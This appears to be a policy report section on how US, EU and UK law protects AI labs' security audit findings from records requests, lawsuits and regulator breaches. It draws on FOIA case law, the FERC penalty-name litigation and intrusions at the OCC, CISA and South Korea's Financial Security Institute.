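Congress has since protected information that companies must hand over. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §681e*, governments generally may not regulate a company using information obtained only from its reports, unless they explicitly accept the reports as a way to meet regulatory duties. CISA must remove the reporter's identity before sharing a report with infrastructure owners or the public.

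The rule implementing this law had gone to the White House for review by 1 October 2026 and will probably apply from early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It will cover companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it may well cover the largest AI labs. If so, a lab that discovered a serious theft of its weights would have to tell CISA even if nobody had been hurt, which the state AI laws don't require. Finding 14 alone would not require a report, because the lab has found a weakness but knows of no incident.

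### A protection that keeps expiring

A company that shares information through one of these channels trusts that the law will still protect it later. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has made that trust difficult. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and one another. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, its protections include limits on liability, an exemption from records requests and a guarantee that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege.

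A threat indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a way to exploit it. The technical part of Finding 14 might therefore qualify if the lab shared it for a cybersecurity purpose. The auditor's judgement that the lab had broken its own policy would not, because nobody needs it to describe the vulnerability. The Act also restricts using shared indicators to regulate companies, so, like PCII, it is better suited to labs seeking help than to regulators inspecting them.

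Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), it expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown, and was restored on 12 November. It expired again for several days after 30 January 2026. Trump signed the next extension on 3 February, and lawmakers made it retroactive to the first expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. But a company deciding whether to share something in October 2025 couldn't have known that the gap would be covered. The Act still protects information shared before an expiry.

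The Act's latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add definitions for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

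The dispute is mostly about speech on social media, not the merits of sharing threat information. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long extension without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the Act with the cybersecurity agency that has the same initials. If Democrats take over the Senate in January, Paul will lose the chair, but it isn't yet clear who would replace him because Peters is retiring.

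The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, and he wants the Act renewed. But it is plausible, because established members already have lawyers and routines for sharing, while a newcomer has to decide whether to build them around a law that might expire in a few weeks. AI labs considering handing over audit findings would mostly be newcomers.

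The uncertainty also affects Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with the help of AI companies. Industry associations quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say the administration has made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections. The clearinghouse would be a sensible place to send an audit finding about widely used commercial software, but of little use for a finding about one lab's badly configured account.

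### Britain's separate channels

Britain uses fewer special categories of protected information. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the regulators for energy, transport, health, water and some digital services can demand security information from companies, inspect them, or require them to appoint an approved inspector. They can use the results for enforcement, with fines of up to £17 million, and may share information with certain other authorities when necessary and proportionate. General laws on confidentiality and official secrets, and exemptions in records law, protect the information regulators hold.

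So an electricity company with a problem like Finding 14 couldn't refuse to hand it over by arguing that the law protects only volunteers. AI labs are not a listed sector, although a lab that also provides cloud computing might qualify for that part of its business. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would add large data centres, which could include some that train or store AI models.

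Companies that want help without risking a fine can go to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and isn't their regulator. In a 2023 agreement with the data protection regulator, the centre confirmed that it would not pass on information an organisation had given it in confidence without first seeking that organisation's consent. American law aims for a similar result by restricting what officials may do with a document. The British arrangement is easier for a company to understand, but it may leave the regulator unaware of a serious weakness that the centre knows about.

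### What a category for AI labs would need

No existing US category reliably protects a full audit report that an AI lab must hand to a regulator. Congress could borrow most of a new one from the laws above. An invented clause might read:

> Protection begins when an auditor records a finding about a large AI developer's security, whether or not a law required the audit. The regulator may use the finding to enforce this Act but must keep its technical details out of public filings. Protection ends two years after the auditor confirms the fix, unless the regulator renews the protection for a stated reason. Nobody may use this section to conceal a violation of law.

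The first sentence follows the transport and nuclear rules, under which protection depends on a document's content, regardless of why the company handed it over. It would protect the auditor's copy as well as the regulator's. It would also have to let the lab share the finding with engineers and suppliers who can fix it, without requiring security clearances. A need to know and a background check would be enough for most findings, and Congress could add stricter storage rules for reproduction steps such as those in Appendix C.

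Labs would object most to the second sentence, since a company that expects a fine may tell its auditor less. That risk is real when reporting is voluntary. In a mandatory audit, the auditor has a right to the evidence, and a regulator that could read about an untrue security policy but not act on it would give the public little protection. Congress could keep PCII's restrictions for anything a lab volunteered beyond the audit, so that labs would still have a reason to ask for help.

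The time limit is harder to choose. Two years is more than long enough to protect the name of an evaluation account, but probably too short for a description of what the lab's monitoring misses. The regulator would have to set different time limits for different parts of each report, and overworked officials might renew everything. Someone outside the regulator should be able to challenge a renewal, as people with authorised access can already challenge a document's classification.

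The clause would also have to bind both state and federal officials, because Illinois will be the first state to receive the audits. It would need to keep protecting findings that regulators already held if Congress let the rest of the law expire. Chemical plants gave the government their vulnerability assessments under a law that lapsed in 2023, and those assessments could still help attackers afterward.

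## Can a records request force the findings out?

Once a US government agency holds an AI lab's full report, anyone can ask for a copy, and the agency needs a legal ground to refuse. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) has nine such grounds, called exemptions. Congress wrote none of them with AI labs in mind. An agency could probably use one or two to withhold the instructions for breaking in, but it would have more trouble withholding the rest, and the dispute could last for years.

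### One request, step by step

Suppose that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has the full report on the invented lab, including Finding 14 on the unlogged account that can read model weights. A reporter emails CISA to ask for it. She doesn't have to give a reason or be American. A rival lab could send the same request, and so could a spy posing as a private individual. Agencies generally can't favour one requester over another, so they have to treat a release to one person as a release to everyone.

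The Freedom of Information Act covers only agency records. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a document qualifies if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. CISA's copy of the report therefore qualifies, even though the auditor wrote it. If CISA's staff had read the report at the lab without taking a copy, only their notes would be agency records. Under the White House accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's board, so no agency has a copy to request. The Act also doesn't apply to Congress, the courts or the states. Illinois has its own records law, but its AI law exempts unredacted audit reports from it.

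CISA must then make a reasonable search and normally answer within 20 working days, though many requests take months or years. Some agencies have tried to shorten the queue. In August 2026 a federal court struck down an Energy Department policy that could have closed thousands of pending requests, according to American Oversight (2026), the group that won the case.

If CISA thinks it may have to release the lab's confidential business information, a 1987 executive order requires the agency to warn the lab and consider its objections. If CISA overrules the lab, the lab can sue to block the release. The reporter can't comment on individual passages because she hasn't read them.

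CISA must show that an exemption covers anything it withholds. Since 2016 it must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids the release. Courts expect more than boilerplate about possible harm. Harm is easy to show for the account name in Finding 14 while the account is open, and much harder a year after the lab has closed it.

CISA must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt passages. A dissatisfied reporter has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and can then sue. The agency bears the burden of proof, and the judge can read the documents privately and doesn't have to defer to the agency's decision. In practice, judges decide most of these cases on sworn statements from officials who have read the documents, and the requester has to dispute those statements without having read the documents.

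### Which exemption would hold?

A regulator that drew up its own list of five labs' open weaknesses couldn't use Exemption 2 to protect it. That exemption covers records about an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended it to internal documents whose release would help people evade the law, and agencies came to rely on it for security documents too. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps showing how far an explosion at a Navy weapons depot would reach. It ruled 8 to 1 that "personnel" limits the exemption to matters such as hiring, pay and employee relations. The Court accepted that releasing the maps might be dangerous, but said the Navy could try another exemption or ask Congress for help.

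Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from someone else, is the closest fit for the lab's report. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made the exemption much easier to use. The Supreme Court dropped the lower courts' long-standing requirement of proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

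Labs keep their weaknesses private, so confidentiality would be easy to prove. It is less clear that a badly configured account counts as "commercial" information. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information isn't commercial merely because a company would lose business if it were released. The case was about the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions. A lab could reply that its weight storage is part of how it makes its product, and a judge might agree. Exemption 4 also wouldn't fully cover a regulator's own conclusions, because the agency didn't obtain those from anyone. If the exemption does apply, CISA has little freedom to choose to publish the findings, because it is a crime for federal employees to release confidential business information without legal authority.

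Exemption 7(F) protects law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. In the leading case, the non-profit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked a federal agency for maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Rio Grande failed. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold them. The court read "law enforcement" to include preventing crime and maintaining security, and it did not require the agency to prove that releasing the maps would definitely endanger anyone.

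A flood map shows directly where people could drown. Finding 14 would endanger people only if a thief copied the weights, got the model running and then used it to hurt people. Officials would have to persuade a judge that this could realistically happen, which would be easier for a model with known dangerous abilities. They would also have to show that they held the report for law enforcement. A copy the Federal Trade Commission obtained in its investigation would probably qualify, while one CISA received to help the lab might not.

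Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and courts rarely question an agency's decision to classify. In *Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld secrecy about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to raise part of a Soviet submarine. The lab's ownership of the report is still an obstacle to classifying it. An agency can classify records that do qualify even after someone has requested them, if a senior official reviews them personally.

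Exemption 8 covers examination reports on banks and other financial institutions, so no AI lab can use it. If Congress copied it for labs, though, it would give them the most complete protection. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), a consumer group sought reports on how well banks were obeying a law on explaining the cost of loans. The D.C. Circuit refused to limit the exemption to information about banks' financial condition, so the reports stayed secret. An equivalent for labs would hide that the lab in the example had published an untrue security policy.

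### Why a specific statute is the firmest protection

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy and either leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. Statutes passed since 2009 must also cite the exemption. In the leading case, *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers in its mind-control programme because a statute protected intelligence sources. Judges ask whether such a statute exists and whether it covers the document. The 2016 harm test doesn't apply. Officials don't need to argue that a password is commercial or show how an unsecured account could lead to a death.

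Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, the category for material that companies volunteer to CISA, has a statute of this kind behind it. If the report had reached CISA by that route, the reporter would probably get little or nothing. Without it, CISA might rely on Exemptions 4 and 7(F) and release something like this:

> The auditor rates Finding 14 critical. (Eight lines removed.) The lab accepts the finding but disputes the rating. (Appendix C removed in full.)

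The reporter would learn that the lab had a serious problem somewhere, and could file the same request again after the lab had fixed it. CISA would then have to explain what harm it still foresaw from releasing the missing eight lines. But under a statute with no time limit, CISA could give the same answer to every later request.

### The power companies nobody would name

A dispute in the electricity industry shows how these rules work when both sides have lawyers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the power industry funds, sets security standards for the grid and audits companies against them. When NERC fines a company, it files a notice of penalty with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC. For cybersecurity violations, NERC has historically filed two versions, a confidential one with the company's name and full details, and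 a public one with fewer details and no name. NERC stopped naming violators in July 2010 under pressure from the industry, according to *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025).

On 25 January 2019, NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 security violations. The previous record was $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. The public version of the notice described repeated failures and, as WSOC-TV reported, a collective "serious risk" to the power system. About a week later, E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* identified the company as Duke Energy, citing several industry sources. The *Wall Street Journal* confirmed the name, according to CIO Dive. Anyone could then connect Duke to the published violations, which withholding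 its name was meant to prevent.

Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner who had spent two decades processing records requests for the federal government, was already trying to get the names of other violators. He filed three requests between December 2018 and August 2019, covering 253 notices and about 1,500 names. FERC's staff persuaded him to narrow them to the first page of each public notice, with the company's name added.

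The companies could object before any release. In January, NRECA (2019), the association of rural electricity cooperatives, did so along with other trade groups, arguing that its members were directly affected. The industry had made a similar argument before. Mabee recounts that when FERC wrote its secrecy rules in 2016, trade associations asked whether a facility's name should count as protected information. FERC answered that a name alone did not, and in 2018 it refused to reconsider.

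FERC did release some names. One disclosure revealed violations by the Californian utility PG&E, according to a note by the law firm Willkie (2019). Another showed that Duke had paid a $5,000 penalty in 2010. In *Duke Redux*, Mabee compared that notice with the one from 2019 and concluded that Duke had broken the same standard again. This is the best argument for publishing names, because without them nobody outside NERC and FERC can tell whether two violations are one company's repeated failure or two companies' separate mistakes.

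The requests also made officials reconsider the system. FERC (2019) said it had received an unprecedented number of them, and on 27 August 2019 FERC and NERC staff proposed a new format in their *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019). It would roughly reverse the old public version by disclosing the violator's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty while keeping the details confidential.

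After hearing from the industry and others, the staff changed their minds and recommended in September 2020 that NERC stop publishing even the redacted notices. Utility Dive reported the concern that naming violators could expose vulnerable systems to further attacks, and quoted Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the new paper "a complete 180". The campaign for names led to the release of some names from past cases, but the public lost access to even the descriptions of new cases.

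The reversal had some justification, since Duke had reported most of its violations itself, and a company that expects to be named in the news may look less hard for problems. But the staff could have withheld the confidential details and still published the names, as they had proposed a year earlier.

### Five years in court

Mabee sued in November 2019. FERC finished reviewing the notices in January 2022, and by his count it released 141 names and withheld 1,349. It justified the refusals under both Exemption 3, citing a 2015 law that protects information about critical electric infrastructure, and Exemption 7(F). FERC (2020) had cited both exemptions in a letter to him about one batch of names.

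FERC's main argument is that a company's name, harmless by itself, becomes dangerous when a reader can match it with a public notice. FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the example of old devices that can't meet current standards because they accept only four-character passwords. Companies can get an exception for these devices, and a notice may mention it. A company that has fixed every violation in the notice may still have the device, so its name would tell an attacker where to find an easily guessed password. Under Exemption 7(F), FERC pointed to the hospital patients and emergency crews who would suffer in a power cut.

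FERC says its staff assessed each name separately. They considered, among other things, whether the company had fixed the problem and since passed an audit, whether the violation was technical or administrative, and how long ago NERC had filed the notice.

Mabee argues that an attacker gains nothing from the name of a company that fixed its violations years ago. NERC's website lists all 1,744 registered companies and what they do, and he thinks that list would be more useful for choosing a target. He points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission names nuclear plants that break its rules. He also objects that customers pay some of these penalties through their bills without knowing it. Another of his objections is that FERC has withheld the names of companies that failed to keep trees away from power lines, on the grounds that the same notices included security violations.

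His strongest evidence is a pair of notices that NERC filed on the same day in July 2010. Both concerned violations of the same standard, on staff training and background checks, and NERC said both companies had fixed them. FERC released one company's name in 2019 and refused to release the other's in 2021. A difference in the confidential versions may explain this, but from the outside it looks arbitrary.

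Mabee's point about the register is weaker, since the register lists companies without their weaknesses. The four-character password is also a fair counterexample to the claim that fixed violations are harmless. But most of FERC's examples of violations, such as late training or an incomplete list of equipment, are past lapses, not lasting features of a network. FERC's fear that old lapses hint at future ones would justify secrecy for almost any company that has ever failed an audit.

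Mabee and FERC also disagree about whether Exemption 3 applies at all. Mabee argues that it doesn't, because a law that lets FERC release some names and withhold others gives it discretion. FERC replies that its staff were deciding which names met the legal definition, and that it has no discretion over those that do. But that definition depends partly on whether the information could be useful to someone planning an attack, so the two sides still have to argue about harm, which Exemption 3 is supposed to avoid. An AI law that protected "sensitive security information" in general terms would lead to the same dispute, while listing reproduction steps, account names and monitoring gaps would leave much less to argue about.

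Mabee also says nothing on file shows that FERC ever designated the names as protected, or that NERC asked for a renewal when the designation's five-year term ran out. FERC's rules keep information non-public after that term until an official removes its designation, but that helps FERC only if it designated the names in the first place.

At least three judges have handled the case, and two of them left for higher courts. In January 2024, FERC gave the third judge ten sample notices to read privately. Mabee was still filing evidence a year later, more than five years after he sued.

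Leaving out a name would hide very little with only a handful of AI labs, though it hides a good deal with more than 1,700 power companies. The staff's 2019 proposal to make the name public and keep the details secret is therefore more workable for AI.

### Records law in the EU and Britain

In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 lets citizens and residents request documents held by the European Commission, including those sent by companies, such as the reports that labs give the Commission's AI Office. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, and it doesn't have to weigh that against the public's interest in knowing. In *Sison v Council* (2007), the EU's top court said that judges should give officials wide discretion over such refusals and check mainly for obvious errors.

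Other exceptions protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, but the Commission must still release a document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. For some kinds of file, such as those on government subsidies to companies, EU courts let the Commission presume that every document is confidential. If the courts extended that presumption to the AI Office's investigations, a requester would have to rebut it without having seen the file.

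Anyone in the world can make a request under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act has exemptions for national security and for information whose disclosure would harm commercial interests, but officials must weigh both against the public interest. The Information Commissioner and then a tribunal can overrule them, though a minister can certify that a national security exemption is needed. A separate exemption for information that a company gave in confidence has no such balancing test, but deciding whether the confidence is enforceable raises a similar question.

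The UK's Freedom of Information Act applies to the AI Security Institute because the Institute is part of a government department. The Act doesn't apply to GCHQ, so nobody can use it to get what a lab told GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. For reports the Act does cover, its balancing test allows an argument that America's Exemption 4 doesn't. A requester could say that the lab had misled its customers about encryption, and that their interest in knowing outweighs the lab's embarrassment.

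### Routes that the exemptions don't close

FOIA's exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. A committee can demand the report from an agency, or subpoena the lab for its own copy. A member who asks alone is usually treated much like any other requester. Agencies often ask committees to keep such material confidential, but they have little power to enforce this. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that he couldn't be prosecuted for it.

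A lawsuit is more likely than a records request to force the findings out. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and the FOIA exemptions don't apply to a company's own copy. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from the security firm Mandiant, and the bank claimed legal privilege over it. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give the report to the customers' lawyers, finding that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons. The bank had also sent it to about 50 employees and four regulators. A lab that has its security audited every year, as Illinois will require, would have an even harder time arguing that an audit was done only for a lawsuit.

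Judges can limit such documents to the lawyers and experts in the case. However, if one side relies on a document at trial, the public normally has a right to see it, and the lab has to persuade the judge to seal the sensitive parts. A court is a better setting for Finding 14 than a website, since a judge could keep Appendix C sealed while disclosing that the lab had no log.

Journalists are under no such order. In the United States they can generally publish information of public importance that they obtained lawfully, even if their source broke the law by passing it on. E&E News identified Duke through industry sources rather than a records request, so stricter handling at FERC might not have kept the name secret.

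## What happens when the regulator itself is hacked or leaks?

An exemption from public records law lets an agency refuse requests for a document, but it doesn't protect the document from someone who has broken into the agency's email. In recent years, intruders have reached confidential files at several regulators, one regulator's analysis has ended up in a newspaper, and Chinese rules appear to pass companies' reports of software flaws to an intelligence service. None of these cases involved an audit of an AI lab, but the US bank supervisor and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, both collect documents that closely resemble one.

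### The bank supervisors' email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises more than 1,000 banks. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned it of unusual activity between a service account and officials' mailboxes. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account. The OCC (2025) wrote to the banks' chief executives that the account had administrator-level privileges and that the logins came through a commercial VPN, which hides where a connection starts. The invented Finding 14 describes much the same weakness, a software account that could read far too much and that nobody monitored.

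Sources differ on how long the OCC email breach lasted. An early Bloomberg story, carried in Claims Journal as *Hackers Spied on 100 US Bank Regulators' Emails for Over a Year* (2025), cited one unnamed person who said it began in June 2023 and involved more than 150,000 emails. An updated version by Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year*, relied on a draft letter from the OCC to Congress, which gave May 2023 and roughly 150,000 emails. The draft letter deserves more weight. If it is right, the intruder could read the email of about 100 officials, including senior deputy comptrollers and the people who supervise international banks, for about 21 months. Nobody had publicly identified the intruder by the time of these reports.

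The OCC's public account of the intrusion grew more serious over several weeks. On 26 February, the OCC reported "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April, it told Congress that the intrusion was a major incident and that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". His wording suggests, but doesn't establish, that the agency's own reviewers may have noticed the problem earlier. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that in July 2024, more than a year into the intrusion, the OCC had described its programme for protecting banks' information as comprehensive.

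By mid-April the OCC had confirmed that the intruder accessed supervisory information that banks had supplied, as well as the OCC's own non-public information. The agency had identified the mailboxes and messages involved but was still reading them. It didn't yet know whether they contained bank customers' data, or whether anyone had offered the material for sale on criminal websites.

The banks feared that the stolen emails would show the intruder their weak points. According to Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, banks regularly give the OCC reports on their cyber defences and assessments of their vulnerabilities. OCC examiners also check whether banks meet security requirements, and the two sides exchange the results. The fear was reasonable, but as of April 2025 the OCC had not told the banks whether the stolen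 emails included such documents.

Even without confirmation, a bank had to assume that the intruders knew every weakness it had emailed to an examiner since May 2023. An AI lab would face an extra difficulty, because an intruder in the regulator's mailbox would see the redacted copy of Finding 14 on the day it arrived, while the account was still open. The intruder would also see later messages, such as a request from the lab for another month to finish the repair.

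### Sixteen years of chemical plants' security plans

Plants holding dangerous chemicals filed their security documents through CISA's online Chemical Security Assessment Tool. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to the Ivanti gateway that connected outside users to the tool. The intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program that accepts commands through a web page, and used it several times over two days. According to SecurityWeek's *Personal and Chemical Facility Information Potentially Accessed in CISA Hack* (2024), the intruder used a flaw that CISA had publicly warned about only days earlier. CISA couldn't yet install a patch, because Ivanti didn't begin releasing them until 31 January, and customers had only a workaround until then.

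These documents are the closest match among the cases here to an AI lab's audit report. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, they could contain the location of a plant's security features, its types of fences, locks and alarms, its cybersecurity controls, and its responses to weaknesses found earlier. The system also held personal details of workers whom the government had checked for terrorist ties.

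The files that may have been exposed went back to June 2007. Congress had let the law behind the programme lapse in July 2023, but when the intruder got in, CISA still held 16 years of submissions that it no longer had the power to collect. Even old files could help an attacker, since a plant that filed its security plan in 2015 may well have had the same fences in 2024.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder took anything or got past the Ivanti device. SecurityWeek wrote that the attackers "likely accessed" the documents, while CISA wrote only that they may have done so. A lack of evidence can mean that nobody kept the right records, as with the lab in Finding 14. CISA had a better reason for its confidence, because it had encrypted all the information and the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. However, the investigators all came from CISA and its parent department, whereas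 the OCC brought in two outside security companies.

The intrusion became public in early March, but CISA (2024) dated its letter to the plants 20 June, 146 days after it had noticed the intruder. The letter did not list which plants' files might have been exposed. Any plant with an unfixed weakness on file therefore went almost five months without a formal warning to fix it quickly.

CISA also had trouble warning the vetted workers. It had never collected their addresses and had no authority to, so it had to ask the plants to tell them. An agency that holds less information exposes less in a breach, but it may be unable to reach the people affected.

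### Three more intrusions in 2026

On 9 November 2026, South Korea's Financial Security Institute, a public body that oversees cybersecurity for banks and insurers, discovered an intruder on a website where financial firms assess how well they protect customers' credit information and submit the paperwork. Segye Ilbo's *'Gatekeeper against cyber threats' also breached* reports that about 3,000 firms are subject to this assessment.

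The financial supervisor uses the same website and can open many firms' files, so its access was the most useful to steal. According to Segye Ilbo's *Hacker who breached the Financial Security Institute seized supervisor-level access*, the intruder exploited a weakness in the system to get the same viewing rights as the supervisor, without taking over any of its real accounts. Other reports describe a fake account with the supervisor's powers. The intruder took about 130 files from 48 firms.

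The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged on the first day that information on member firms' security status might have leaked. The institute later said that the website held no vulnerability results or system diagrams, and that most of the stolen files were administrative, according to Tin Tức's *South Korea's Financial Security Institute hit by cyberattack* (2026). The estimate of the harm shrank in Seoul but grew at the OCC, so firms can't rely on a regulator's first account, which may overstate or understate the harm. The intruder did get details of about 350 users of the system, and a list of the people who handle security paperwork at financial firms would help attackers send them convincing fake emails.

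The institute had received a warning about this system four years earlier. Min, in *Why the Financial Security Institute was breached*, a report for the broadcaster SBS, recounts that a government audit in 2022 criticised the institute for letting firms' staff open assessment material on poorly protected computers. The institute responded by accepting logins only from internet addresses it had approved in advance, and told the government so. It later dropped the restriction because many firms preferred the old arrangement. The intruder connected from more than 200 addresses. The institute replies that the restriction might not have stopped the attack, which is fair if the real weakness was in how the system granted permissions. But the institute had quietly undone its fix for an audit finding, and a yearly retest might have caught that.

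A separate audit in 2025 had also criticised the institute's websites and its management of user accounts, according to *Regulator begins special audit of Financial Security Institute* (Lee, 2026). Whether the institute had fixed those problems was still unconfirmed. The government was due to start a special audit on 16 November to examine how the breach happened, how much had leaked and how the institute responded.

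The files in the other two cases were less relevant because neither agency was holding a list of security weaknesses. In late January, someone used a French official's stolen login to search the national register of bank accounts and reached data on 1.2 million of them, according to Help Net Security's *Data on 1.2 million French bank accounts accessed in registry breach* (2026). That case shows how much data an intruder can reach with one official's login. In November the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which receives banks' reports of suspicious customers, took some systems offline after an intrusion. It had not said how the intruder got in or whether any data was missing, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*.

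### The nine substations

In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that attackers could black out the entire United States by disabling nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations on a hot summer day. The figure came from an internal study by FERC, the federal energy regulator. The newspaper obtained the results without anyone hacking FERC. Its former chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, had briefed officials at other agencies, in Congress and at the White House, and the results had circulated for months.

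The newspaper didn't name the nine substations. FERC's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, acknowledged this but still condemned the article, arguing that it gave potential attackers a roadmap. Her criticism seems too strong if it is about the number alone. An attacker who knows that nine would be enough still doesn't know which nine, and anyone who could work that out by modelling the grid didn't need the newspaper. But attackers could learn from the article that the list existed and that a regulator had it.

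The Energy Department's inspector general investigated and reported in April 2014 that at least one FERC presentation on the grid should have been classified from the start. His fuller report in January 2015 found that FERC staff had handled and shared the analyses inconsistently and had not made sure that anyone properly assessed how sensitive they were. Part of the problem was recognizing that the study was sensitive. Substations stand in open fields and many appear on maps, so each item in the study could look harmless, but FERC's own staff had created sensitive information by combining them.

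Staff at an AI regulator could do the same without noticing. Suppose they read redacted reports from five labs and write a slide concluding that three of the labs depend on the same company to manage their encryption keys. Because the staff drew that conclusion themselves, no lab marked it as confidential. An official might then show the slide at a meeting with other agencies, as Wellinghoff did with his results. The banking and energy rules described earlier would protect a regulator's own analysis, but only if somebody recognised that it needed protection.

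It is hard to find a public benefit that depended on the leaked number. FERC had ordered new rules on physical protection for the most important substations five days before the article appeared. Senators had pressed for such rules in February, after an earlier article about gunmen who fired on a California substation in 2013. That article put pressure on the regulator without using the study.

### When the rules pass reports to the spies

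A regulator's files can also reach spies without a break-in or leak if the government shares them with its own intelligence service. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any flaw they learn of in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not there is a fix. They generally may not publish the flaw before a fix exists, or tell foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry enforces the spirit of these rules quite strictly. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs on servers all over the world, and told its developers. The ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly told the government too.

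*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used mainly Chinese public documents to trace where such reports go. It found that the ministry's database shared them with China's national cyber emergency centre, whose partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Other partners were a university and a security company with past links to military hacking.

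This is good evidence that the route exists, but it doesn't show that a particular flaw travelled along it and was then used by hackers. Microsoft offered some indirect support in 2022, when it reported that China-based groups were using more previously unknown flaws and judged that the new rule had probably contributed. But the groups might simply have become better at finding flaws themselves, and Microsoft couldn't see inside the ministry.

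For an AI lab, this matters immediately only for software it sells in China. But in democracies too, other parts of the government may be able to read what a regulator receives. The EU has started to require that flaws attackers are already using be reported within 24 hours, and critics raised the same worry about intelligence services. The American National Security Agency has long kept some of the flaws it finds secret so that it can spy with them. It wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit one such flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue and disrupted British hospitals.

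The NSA was not acting as a regulator and had found that flaw itself, but WannaCry is still the clearest example of serious public harm from a government losing control of a security weakness. It also gives labs a reason to ask whether an agency that receives their findings may pass them to colleagues who break into computers. CISA and the NSA are in separate departments, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which also conducts hacking operations.

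### Do state attackers look for lists like these?

In October 2025, F5, an American company whose equipment directs and protects network traffic for large organisations, disclosed that a state-backed intruder had gained long-term access to its systems. The intruder had downloaded source code and information on flaws that F5 was still fixing. F5 said that none of the flaws was critical and that it knew of no attacks using them, and it released a large batch of patches the same day. CISA gave federal agencies a week to update the most important products.

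F5 is a private company, so its breach is little evidence of how well regulators protect their files. It does show what a well-resourced intruder considers worth taking when it has time to look around. We can't tell whether the intruder came for the flaw records or picked them up along with the code, but the difference doesn't matter much for an AI lab, since the intruder gets the list of flaws either way.

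F5 noticed the intruder in August and told the public in October, after the Justice Department allowed a delay. Its engineers had about two months to prepare fixes while the thief held the list. The patches were ready when customers learned of the breach, but until then customers couldn't take precautions. A regulator that lost labs' findings would face the same choice about when to disclose, but with less control, because the labs would have to make the repairs.

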